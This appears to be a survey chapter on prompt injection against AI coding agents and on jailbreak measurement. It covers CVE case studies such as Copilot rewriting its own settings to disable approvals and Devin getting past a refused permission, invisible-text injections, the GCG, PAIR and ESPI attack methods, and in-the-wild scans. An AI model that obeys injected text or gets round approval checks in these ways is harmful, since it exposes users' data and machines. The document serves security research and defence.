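| Hidden text hijacks the agent | 4 | Jules obeyed instructions that no user could see |
| The attack persists in the agent's memory | 1 | Windsurf kept leaking data in later sessions |
| Other | 3 | An experimental virus; missing access checks |

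The count for persistence is low partly because an attacker who can run commands can install a program that starts with the computer, and so does not need the agent's memory.

Most of the leaks used routes familiar from earlier attacks on chat assistants. Cursor could draw diagrams from a text notation called Mermaid, and a diagram could include an image from any web address. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes a test in which the programmer only asked Cursor to explain a source file, but a comment in the file made it search the project for secret keys and put them in an image's address.

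Cognition's Devin runs on its own computer in the cloud and works with little supervision. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes a GitHub issue that mentioned a "support tool" and linked to Rehberger's website. Devin followed the link, downloaded the tool and tried to run it, but the system refused permission. Devin then opened another terminal, made the file executable and ran it, giving Rehberger control of the machine. In some runs Devin soon cancelled the program, so Rehberger set the server to collect secrets as soon as a machine connected.

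An attack on a cloud agent such as Devin reaches the rented machine and any keys the customer has stored there. Agents like Copilot and Claude Code normally run on the programmer's own computer, so an attack reaches that computer instead. Rehberger advised Devin's customers not to connect it to a private company network, where an attacker could use the rented machine to reach other machines.

The attack on Jules used "tag" characters from Unicode, the standard for encoding text. These characters mirror ordinary letters but do not appear on screen. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes a GitHub issue with a visible request for a harmless code comment and a hidden request for an extra function. Jules wrote the function, compiled the program and ran it. Rehberger had reported to Google in February 2024 that its models read these characters. Models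 at that time rarely acted on them, but the more capable Gemini 2.5 often did, which made the attack practical.

For the last post, Rehberger built an experimental virus from flaws that had let injected text run code in Copilot, Amazon Q, Kiro and Amp that summer. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a project file with separate instructions for each agent. Whichever agent read the file would download a program that looked for other projects on the computer, added the same instructions to them and uploaded the changes. A colleague who then downloaded one of those projects and asked an agent about it would spread the virus. Rehberger made each step wait for approval, kept the test to demonstration projects and published after the vendors had patched the flaws.

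### How the vendors responded

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | Fixed on 6 June, with a CVE |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June | Fixed on 12 August, with a CVE |
| Amazon Q | 4 July | Fixed on 17 July, no CVE |
| Kiro | 15 July | Fixed on 1 August, no CVE |
| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged; no word on a fix after 120 days |
| OpenHands | 13 March | Acknowledged after a reminder; no fix announced by 10 August |
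| Jules (hidden text) | 26 May | Still vulnerable on 15 August |

Willison (2025) suggests in *The Summer of Johann* that some vulnerabilities went unfixed mostly because a fix would have made the tool much less useful. Anthropic could shorten a list of commands without users noticing much, but Cognition would have had to stop Devin from freely opening websites and running programs, the abilities customers pay for.

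The quick fixes were less complete than the table suggests. Rehberger found that Amazon Q treated `find`, a command for locating files, as harmless, although it can also start any other program. AWS asked him to delay publishing the flaw for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE, then decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* calls this hard to understand, since the programmer only had to ask about a file in a downloaded project.

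AWS replied in October with a public bulletin, *Prompt Injection Issues in Kiro and Q IDE plugins* (2025), which confirms the repairs but describes the flaws as harder to exploit than Rehberger did. For example, it says that attacking Kiro required "local system access", but Rehberger's instructions were in a source file, which anyone can put on the internet. The bulletin also says that Kiro now asks for confirmation "when configured in Supervised mode", which left out users who let it work on its own, an omission that mattered again in 2026.

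### An agent that changed its own settings

The Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, arose because Copilot had to ask before running a command in VS Code but could create and edit files in the project folder without asking, and saved its changes immediately. VS Code keeps some of its settings in a file in that folder. One experimental setting, available in the normal version of the program, turned off all of Copilot's requests for confirmation.

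Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack that connects these facts:

1. Copilot reads the attacker's text, which could be in a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or a reply from an MCP server.
2. The text makes Copilot add the setting to the file, which needs no approval.
3. VS Code applies the setting at once, and Copilot stops asking.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command. The text can include a different command for Windows, macOS and Linux.

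Rehberger's demonstration opened the calculator, the usual harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs on someone's machine. Another version connected the computer to a remote-control server. He also made the attack work with invisible characters, but that was less reliable. Some models ignored the characters, and VS Code usually displayed a warning.

Microsoft's account, reprinted in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), agrees with Rehberger on the main points. It says an attacker could run code, dates the fix to 12 August, and credits Rehberger along with Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk, who had found the flaw separately. It rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10 and further attacks as "less likely". But a programmer could hardly recognise the attack from this notice, because it calls the flaw a command injection and mentions neither prompt injection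 nor the settings file. The only affected product it names is Visual Studio 2022, a different program from VS Code, where Rehberger had demonstrated the attack.

MITRE's CVE catalogue entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no attacks but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

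In November 2025 Marzuk announced a way around the first fix in a post on X, which Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces, and Microsoft issued a second fix. The notice for the second fix, summarised in STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), does name VS Code and gives a slightly higher score of 8.

### A list of harmless commands

The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-55284, let an attacker steal data but not run arbitrary programs. Claude Code read the project's files without asking but normally asked for permission before running a command. Rehberger noticed that it ran `whoami`, which prints the user's name, without asking, and found a list of such exempt commands in the program's code. He asked Claude whether any of them could be misused, and it picked out four that look up domain names. An attacker can use any of the four to send out stolen text as part of the domain name,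 as in the SalesBleed attack.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how text in a source file made Claude Code read an API key from the project and leak it by looking up a domain name that contained it. Claude refused when Rehberger asked for this openly, but complied once he disguised which file he wanted. It also refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use, but accepted one of Rehberger's own. Training a model to recognise the usual signs of a test had taught it little about the attack itself, since a thief would not use a tester's domain.

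Rehberger suggested removing the four commands from the list, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4, eleven days after the report. The official description, in NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, closely matches Rehberger's. It attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", gives the same score of 7.1 and says that an attacker needs to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context. The score reflects a high risk to confidentiality and none to the integrity of the user's files, which fits an attack that could only steal data. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared on 16 August, five days after Rehberger's post and ten weeks after the fix. Claude Code updates itself, so most users had the fix before the flaw was made public.

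Amazon Q ran some of the same lookup commands without asking, and AWS fixed that on 29 July.

### The AI Kill Chain

*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper that sums up the series, reports more than two dozen flaws and calls the pattern behind them the AI Kill Chain. The chain consists of prompt injection, a confused deputy (the hijacked model, acting with its user's permissions) and automatic tool invocation, in which the software acts without asking for approval.

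Willison's lethal trifecta inspired the Kill Chain, which also covers an agent that deletes a project without stealing anything and helps developers find the fault. No vendor can yet reliably prevent the first two links, so a fix has to break the last one.

Both flaws above fit this. Claude Code ran its exempt commands without approval from the start. The only important thing Copilot could do without approval was write files, but it could use that ability to remove the approval requirement for everything else. A tester who checked only whether Copilot asked before running a command would have missed the flaw, because it did ask.

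The link is hard to remove because confirmation prompts annoy people. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested Copilot Chat in VS Code against prompt injection and found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best but could still be "reliably tricked", in The Stack's words. Stepankin hopes better models will one day need fewer confirmations, but thinks users must watch closely for now.

The paper also argues that the industry is getting used to insecure design. It borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for organisations that break their own safety rules, suffer no harm and gradually stop seeing this as a breach. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger applies the term to companies that rely on a model's output as if it were a security control. In Ethiack's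 interview *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, Rehberger adds that companies also pass the responsibility to users. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a talk on the same work, gives an example. When Rehberger showed that a web page could make Claude download and run malware while operating a computer, Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already mentioned such risks. Google has listed flaws of this kind as known issues.

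The series is good evidence that several vendors shipped designs they knew to be unsafe. It is weaker evidence that standards slipped over time, because one month's posts cannot show whether standards were higher before, and several vendors fixed their flaws within weeks. Google's handling of invisible text is a better example of such a drift. Google accepted the first report as valid in February 2024, but its new Gemini 3 still followed instructions written in invisible text, according to Rehberger's slides of December 2025. Willison, in a post with the same title as Rehberger's essay, worries that nobody will act until an attack causes serious economic harm. Vaughan's theory predicts the same, because each month without a disaster makes the practice look safer.

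### What one tester's choice of products can show

Rehberger found at least one flaw in each of the twelve coding agents, so the problem was not confined to one company or model. The attacks transferred easily. The web page that had made Claude run malware in 2024 made OpenHands run malware too, and Rehberger changed only the program it downloaded (Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*).

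The series does not show what share of coding agents had such flaws, because Rehberger chose the products, and someone who publishes a month of bugs has no reason to write about a product that passed. The number of posts also does not show which vendors had the worst security. Devin is the subject of three posts and Copilot of one, but the Copilot flaw exposed programmers' own computers. The posts also contain few success rates. Rehberger says that attacks often work on the first attempt once an agent has reached a hostile page, and that hidden text is less dependable, but he gives no number of trials for either claim.

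Other groups chose their products differently and also found many flaws. *Takedown* (2025), an academic analysis of eight widely used coding agents, found 15 security issues, which it attributes to weak policies and programming errors. Eight products is a small sample, but choosing them by popularity is fairer than choosing by a tester's interest. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) replaced the single tester with a program, AIShellJack, that attacks coding editors automatically. Soon after Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025, the firm Tracebit found that the tool would silently run malicious commands when a user asked it to look through untrusted code (Tracebit).

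That December, Marzuk published a larger collection of more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. According to The Hacker News (2025), these attacks used ordinary features of the editor around the agent, which had been harmless while only a person could operate them, and did not depend on changing the agent's settings. Three people had reported the same Copilot flaw within weeks of each other, which suggests that it was easy to find, but the IDEsaster flaws show that many others were harder to find.

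Together, these findings make it likely that most coding agents of 2025 had a serious flaw of this kind, but they do not show how often attackers used such flaws against real programmers.

### Flaws found in 2026

In August 2025 Rehberger showed that Kiro could edit the file that lists its MCP servers, which includes the command that starts each one (Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*). Kiro rereads the file whenever it changes, so a new entry runs at once. The weakness came back in February 2026. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how Nicole Fishbein of the security firm Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security carried out a similar attack from a web page.

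The page looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in white letters one pixel high. A user asked Kiro to fetch it and approved the request to open an unfamiliar site. Kiro then wrote a new server into the file and started it without asking about either step. Sometimes a warning appeared, but Kiro loaded the new settings whatever the user answered. The attack worked within one or two attempts. The test program sent out only the computer's name, username and system type, but it could have done anything the user could. The user in the demonstration told Kiro to follow the instructions on the page, which made the attack easier than if the user had asked for a summary.

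AWS said on 3 April that it had fixed the flaw, and Fishbein confirmed the fix in version 0.11.130. AWS issued no CVE for it, but in June it published *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) for a closely related flaw, which the security firm Cymulate had reported. That flaw let Kiro write to other files that run automatically, and AWS fixed it in version 0.11. AWS wrote that "remote unauthenticated actors" might exploit it, whereas in 2025 it had said that an attacker needed access to the computer. The new description is the accurate one, and it also fits Rehberger's original report.

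Claude Code's newer flaws also resemble the old one. The tool could open any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking, because its developers had approved the whole domain. Anyone can create pages there, so an attacker could use one to receive stolen data (Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*). Guan's *Second Time, Same Sandbox* explains how a special character in a server's name could get it past the check in Claude Code's sandbox as an approved site, while the computer connected to a different one. The attacker already had to be running code inside the sandbox, which is the situation sandboxes are built for. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* found that another of Claude's sandboxes let domain name lookups out even though it blocked web traffic.

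Two flaws in Cursor called DuneSlide received the most severe ratings in 2026, each with a score of 9.8. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) reports that injected text could escape the sandbox without a click from the user and overwrite the program that enforces the sandbox. It also lists a flaw in six coding assistants that undermines the approval prompt. A hostile project contains a symbolic link, a file that stands in for another file elsewhere. The prompt shows the harmless name, the user agrees, and the agent changes a file outside the project. Adversa AI sells protection for agents, but the evidence supports its advice not to rely on the prompt.

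*The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) reports research by the monitoring company Datadog on projects that include their own settings. When a user marks such a project as trusted, its MCP settings in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or its environment settings in Claude Code can run code before the user types anything. The model is not involved, so neither better training nor a confirmation before each command would help. Maher advises opening unfamiliar projects on a disposable machine that holds no valuable credentials.

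## How a flaw is proved: a working demonstration or a success rate

Almost none of the published attacks on coding agents came with a success rate. Rehberger and the other testers showed that an attack worked on a named product on a certain date, and most vendors accepted that as proof. Academic researchers who study jailbreaks instead want to know how often an attack works, on which models, and whether it beats earlier attacks on the same test.

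| Step | Bug hunter | Jailbreak researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | A live product, as its users get it | Several models, usually without a product around them |
| Prepare | Map what the product reads, what it may do and how data can leave | Fix a list of harmful requests |
| Attack | Rework one text until a whole chain succeeds | Run the same algorithm on every request |
| Decide what counts | The stolen data turns up where the tester can see it | A judge, often another model, marks each reply |
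| Report | The steps, the date and a recording | An attack success rate for each model |

### A chain that ends on the tester's screen

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) retells an example of the bug hunter's method, Rehberger's 2024 attack on the chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek's web page displayed the model's replies, and if a reply contained HTML with a script in it, the browser ran the script. The script could then read the token that kept the user logged in. Rehberger gave the model a script encoded in base64 and told it to decode the script and print only the result. The browser ran the script and displayed a box containing the user's login token.

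Nobody has to judge such a result, because the box either appears or it doesn't. The same was true of Bing Chat, where a planted secret appeared in Rehberger's server log. The tester then writes down the steps so that the vendor can repeat them, and usually adds a video. Write-ups seldom include failed versions, though Rehberger's post on Google Bard mentions ten attempts.

Learning how the product works often matters more than the wording of the attack. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a shop's chatbot that gave anyone who typed an order number the customer's email and delivery address. The order numbers were three fixed letters and six digits, so an attacker could count through them, and the shop's software never checked who was asking. Sumit Shah, who reported the flaw in 2025, needed only polite questions. A test of how well the model refuses forbidden requests would have missed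 this flaw, because looking up orders was the chatbot's job.

### A fixed list and a judge

Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, complain that most surveys of the field treat the language model as the attacker's final target and overlook its use as a route into the application around it. For a jailbreak study, though, the model is the right target, because the question is whether its training holds. For N harmful requests and a judge J that marks each reply r as 1 (the model complied) or 0, the measure is

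attack success rate = (J(r₁) + J(r₂) + … + J(r_N)) / N

Three works from 2023 and 2024 set the pattern. Their numbers are out of date because vendors have long since replaced the models tested, but later papers still use their methods as a baseline.

One is the search for gibberish suffixes that Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues published in July 2023. Their algorithm is called GCG, for greedy coordinate gradient. It looks for a suffix of 20 tokens that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. A model that has started to agree will probably carry on. If x is the request, s the suffix and y the agreeable opening, the algorithm tries to make the loss

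L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

as small as possible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 possible suffixes, far too many to try. GCG therefore takes these steps:

1. It starts from a meaningless suffix and computes the gradient of the loss, which estimates, for each of the 20 positions, which replacement tokens would lower it.
2. It shortlists the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
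3. It picks 512 single-token changes at random from the shortlists and measures the actual loss for each.
4. It keeps the best one and starts again, for up to 500 rounds.

Computing a gradient requires a model's internal weights, which are public only for open models. Zou and colleagues summed the loss over many requests and several open models to find suffixes that were not tied to any one request or model, then tried these suffixes on closed models. On GPT-3.5, the success rate over 388 requests rose from 1.8% for plain requests to 86.6%. On GPT-4 it rose from 8.0% to 46.9%, but on Claude 2 it reached only 2.1%. The higher figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, so they include repeated tries. Zou and colleagues suspected that transfer to OpenAI's models was easier because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

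*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes it impossible to do both. For example, the prompt can demand that the reply open with an agreeable phrase, a technique that GCG in effect automates. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read base64 from the huge body of text it first trains on, but its much smaller safety training may contain no harmful requests in base64, so it can interpret such a request without having been trained to refuse it. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on every request in a collection from the model developers' own safety tests.

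By then almost every paper used its own requests, models and judge, so nobody could compare their success rates. In 2024 Patrick Chao, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released JailbreakBench, which standardizes all three. It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 100 harmless ones on similar subjects to catch models that refuse too much, and a public store of the exact attack texts so that others can rerun them. Many early studies had counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human markers on 300 replies, this method agreed with the humans only 56% of the time, while a good language model instructed to act as judge agreed about 91% of the time. The choice of judge can therefore easily affect a success rate more than the choice between two attacks.

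### What later papers changed

A filter can catch GCG's suffixes by measuring how improbable the text is, so the next generation of attacks used fluent language. In PAIR, one model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and rewrites its attempt, often succeeding within twenty tries. TAP does the same but explores several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones, and neither method needs the target's weights.

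Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, have since tested GCG, PAIR and TAP on assistants that manage email. In the revised version of their study, which used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GCG hijacked the agent in 5.00% of trials, PAIR in 26.04% and TAP in 33.13%. A method known for its success rate may therefore do little when an attacker gets one email and no feedback. The result does not measure how well GCG still works as a jailbreak, because the study gave it a different goal, optimised its text against one setup and sent that text unchanged to others.

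Vendors have also borrowed methods from academic research. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company's security team tests Gemini with a version of TAP, which was originally designed to make models produce things like hate speech. Google changed the goal to security violations and assumed an attacker who can see only the text that the system returns.

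### One time in five

An attacker whose injected email hijacks an assistant 20% of the time can improve the odds by sending more emails. If the attempts are independent, five emails all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so at least one succeeds 67% of the time. With ten emails, the chance rises to 89%. Yet a 20% success rate looks weak in an academic table, and the attack would fall short of OpenAI's bounty rules, which ask for a hijack that works at least half the time.

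Tries are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next, and an average success rate doesn't show whether they are. Imagine two groups of 100 assistants, both with an average rate of 20%. In the first group, each email has a 20% chance of hijacking any assistant, so sending five to each will hijack about 67 of them. In the second, 20 assistants are always hijacked and 80 never are, so five emails each will hijack the same 20 as one email would. If pᵢ is the chance of hijacking assistant i in one try, the share hijacked at least once in k tries is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, which is highest when all the assistants are equally vulnerable. The share hijacked after five tries is therefore at most about 67% if the attacker learns nothing between them. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the email can exceed that.

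An attacker who sends one email each to a thousand strangers can expect to hijack 200 assistants if the average success rate is 20%, whichever group they resemble.

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested repeated attacks through skills, which are files of instructions that users download to teach an agent a task, such as making presentations. They hid harmful instructions in the skills, including orders to delete the user's files or encrypt them as ransomware does, and gave the agents ordinary work. They measured how often an attack succeeded in one run, and how many of the instructions succeeded at least once in five runs. In one version of the five-run test, they moved the instruction to different lines of the file. In the other, they also changed the skill and the user's task.

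| Model | One run | Five runs, if independent | Five runs, different lines | Five runs, everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 64% | 38.9% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 58% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 96% | 66.7% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 99% | 72.2% | 83.3% |

For all eight models in the study, the five-run results are well below what independent runs would produce. Apparently each model nearly always refuses some instructions and nearly always follows others. For Opus 4.5, the four extra runs barely raised the success rate. The comparison is rough, because the one-run column covers 82 cases, while the five-run columns cover 36 and use a different judge. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 8.5% to 8.3% when the lines varied, which could not happen if the cases were the same.

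Attempts also affect each other when they share a conversation. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each attack ten times in a row in one chat. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time, at first with long explanations and by the end with little more than a word. Its earlier refusals were part of the input for each new reply, so ten refusals in one chat are weaker evidence of resistance than refusals in ten separate chats.

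### What each kind of proof leaves open

A demonstration proves real consequences in one version of one product. If a private email has arrived on a stranger's server, nobody has to argue about whether the model's answer was harmful. But a demonstration gives little idea of how often the attack works, even when the tester counts successes. Tenet's coding agent followed the planted instructions in nine out of ten attempts, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A demonstration can also become impossible to check, because the vendor can change the model or the web page overnight, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the attack.

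A success rate allows comparisons that a single demonstration does not. In the email study, the same attack succeeded in 57.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. But the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests does not predict harm in a product. Forwarding an email is not a harmful request in itself, so a model could refuse all 100 requests in JailbreakBench and still forward a user's mail to an attacker.

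What counts as a successful attack depends on the setting. Schmotz and colleagues included instructions that could be either helpful or hostile, such as one to upload a backup of every edited document to a central server. Without a policy, the agents carried out such instructions between 41% and 79% of the time, depending on the model. Whether the upload is a security failure depends on who owns the server. The researchers therefore reran each case under a company policy that allowed the action and under one that forbade it, and counted a clear failure only when the agent broke the policy. Bug hunters rarely have this problem because they own the server used in their demonstrations.

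### HouYi and the first sample of commercial applications

In June 2023 Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and colleagues used a fixed method, as academics do, to attack the kind of applications bug hunters target. Their attack, HouYi, is modeled on how testers probe websites for SQL injection. It joins an opening that looks like normal input to the application, a separator that gets the model to treat everything before it as finished, and the attacker's request. HouYi adjusts these parts based on the application's responses, without access to the code or the developer's prompt.

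The researchers ran it on 36 real applications built on language models and found 31 vulnerable, or 86%. Ten vendors confirmed the findings. Unlike single demonstrations, the test showed how many products in a sample had the flaw. The harm was limited, however, because the attacker typed the text as a user. A successful attack could extract the developer's prompt or use the application's paid access to a model for other purposes, but it did not expose anyone's mailbox.

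### Sixty-three email agents

Wu and colleagues did test mailboxes, with an attacker who knows only the victim's email address and sends one message, which the victim's agent later reads. They argue that an open order to forward private mail usually fails because it conflicts with the user's request and with the model's training to refuse suspicious commands. Their attack, ESPI, disguises the email as a technical notice from the mail system. The notice reports a fault, such as a full mailbox or a stuck message, cites a rule for handling it, and presents what the attacker wants done as the fix. The agent then forwards or deletes mail so that it can continue with the user's task.

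The researchers first tested this under controlled conditions, with four popular frameworks for building agents, six models and four goals: stealing mail, sending phishing messages to the victim's contacts, giving the user false information, and cluttering or deleting the mailbox. They used five versions of the email for each combination of model and goal on every framework, for a total of 480 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the result was visible from outside. For theft, a planted email had to arrive in the attacker's account, and for clutter, at least ten new drafts had to appear.

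The attack succeeded in 353 trials, or 73.54%. Plain orders to the agent, written in four standard forms, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. The attack's success rate fell to 23.13% without the false fault report and to 40.42% without the explanation that led from fault to repair. Four widely used spam and phishing filters flagged no more than 9.17% of the emails.

The 127 failures, which a bug hunter would normally discard, are also informative. In 48 of them the model doubted or ignored the notice or its proposed repair, in 16 it refused openly, and in 12 the agent stopped to ask for confirmation. Another 12 failed because a tool was missing or the framework crashed, so those cases don't measure the model's resistance.

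Wu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 69.42% to 77.29%, but this treats the 480 trials as independent. The trials used only 120 different emails, each sent to four frameworks, so the true uncertainty is larger. Companies that test their own systems by attacking them can make a similar mistake on a bigger scale. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, and that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

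The researchers then tested 63 working applications, found by searching the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. The sample therefore leans towards software with public code and leaves out the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into their own mail services. They ran every application on Gmail with each of the six models, then ran the compatible ones on ten email services with GPT-5.2. The attack succeeded in all 870 cases, after an average of 1.84 tries in the first set and 1.89 in the second. The 63 applications running GPT-5.2 on Gmail appear in both sets, so there seem to have been 807 different combinations.

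The 100% result comes from retrying. In the first set, the team needed 696 tries to hijack 378 agents, so 54% of tries succeeded. In the controlled trials, tries at the same goal, stealing mail, had succeeded 77% of the time. Real applications were apparently somewhat harder to hijack on any one try, but all were hijacked after enough tries. All but six let the agent act without asking the user.

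Together, the two methods show more than either could alone, because the study demonstrates theft from working software, in a sample chosen by a stated rule, and counts the tries. Vendors have acknowledged some of the reports. The study also tested defences, and those that only reminded the model to be careful or marked the email as data left the success rate above 70%. A check that queried the mail server to see whether the reported fault existed, and then assessed whether the repair fitted the user's task, stopped all 480 attacks. That is encouraging, but the researchers designed the check for this attack and tested it on no other.

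### Seven models in one deliberately weak application

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian started with server-side request forgery, a classic web flaw in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. They built TicketOracle, a concert website whose assistant has one tool, which fetches web addresses. An administrative interface on the same machine can list and delete users. It accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant can reach it but outsiders cannot.

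In April 2026 they tried four direct attacks on seven models, asking the assistant to check for running services, read users' records, delete a user, and do the same at an address that returns no reply. They tried each attack ten times on each model, and 143 of the 280 attempts (51%) succeeded. That average describes none of the models well. Llama 3.3 obeyed all 40 times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro refused to probe for services but deleted the user all ten times. The application was the same throughout, so the differences came from the models.

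The researchers then gave the assistant a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others, which stopped every direct attack. They also planted a hostile review on the site for the assistant to read when an innocent visitor asked about a concert. Llama's failures rose from six in ten without the list to ten in ten with it, and the paper concludes that the defence strengthened the attack on this model. But the researchers had also added to the review a false announcement that the list now included the administrative address, and this change could explain the rise.

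TicketOracle's makers left out any check on addresses, so the experiment cannot show how many real websites have the flaw. It does separate the model's contribution from the application's, which a demonstration on a live product cannot do. Software that refuses to fetch internal addresses would have protected all seven models, including Llama.

### Whether criminals use these attacks

Neither kind of proof shows that anyone outside research uses prompt injection. During 2026 several companies went looking.

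In April Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. It looked for familiar prompt injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, had Gemini sort the results by intent, and had people check them. Most of the hits were articles about prompt injection. The rest were largely pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and requests that AI systems stay away, one of which lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few sites tried to steal data or make an assistant delete the user's files, but their methods were crude. Google did not find significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of pages.

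The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for similar phrases, and its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists attempts at financial fraud, data destruction and API key theft. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests some people were using shared tools.

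Both searches would miss the best attacks. EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI, and the notices that Wu and colleagues sent looked like mail errors, so a search for stock phrases would find neither. A web search would also miss them because they arrive by email. The scans are good evidence that crude attempts are common, but they don't do much to establish that skilled ones are rare.

Finding an injection on a web page doesn't show that it works. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study of injections already on the web, found that models followed them at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models that received pages as plain text, and keeping the page structure lowered it.

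Some attempts have a clear criminal purpose. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page past an AI system that reviews ads. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

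Criminals have also begun to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from the same month, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. The calendar version resembles the attack that Nassi and colleagues had published a year earlier. The quality of the tools varies, and one hid its instructions in a part of a PDF that an assistant might never read. Proofpoint still found that most reports of prompt injection came from researchers, and guessed that criminals had little reason to change while deceiving people directly worked so well.

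The clearest case of damage involved Cline, one of the coding agents in Rehberger's series. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort the issues people filed on its public project, and security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue could take over the bot. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Eight days later, an unknown attacker released an altered version of Cline. For eight hours, it installed the agent OpenClaw on the computer of every developer who updated.

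The attack did not begin as a copy of Khan's post. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that the attacker had filed an issue containing a prompt injection by 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. Cline's developers removed the vulnerable bot about half an hour after the post appeared, so the attacker presumably already had whatever was needed to publish the release. How the attacker learned of the flaw is unclear. Keeping the flaw secret would not have prevented this attack, though fixing it sooner might have.

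Criminals have used the technique outside research, and so has at least one company. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agent's operating instructions. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company had sent the prompts to combat abuse of its services.

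## Reporting a flaw to a vendor

Most of the flaws described so far became public through coordinated disclosure, an established routine in software security. The finder privately sends the vendor the steps of the attack. Someone at the vendor, or at a company that receives reports on its behalf, repeats the attack and judges its severity, a stage known as triage. After the vendor repairs the product, both sides publish, and the vendor's notice credits the finder. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days as the usual wait before publishing. The deadline allows the vendor time to fix the flaw, and the finder is free to publish if the vendor hasn't acted by then.

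This routine developed around programs that behave the same way each time, that users install themselves, and that a programmer can fix permanently, but many AI assistants have none of these traits.

### Where AI products strain the routine

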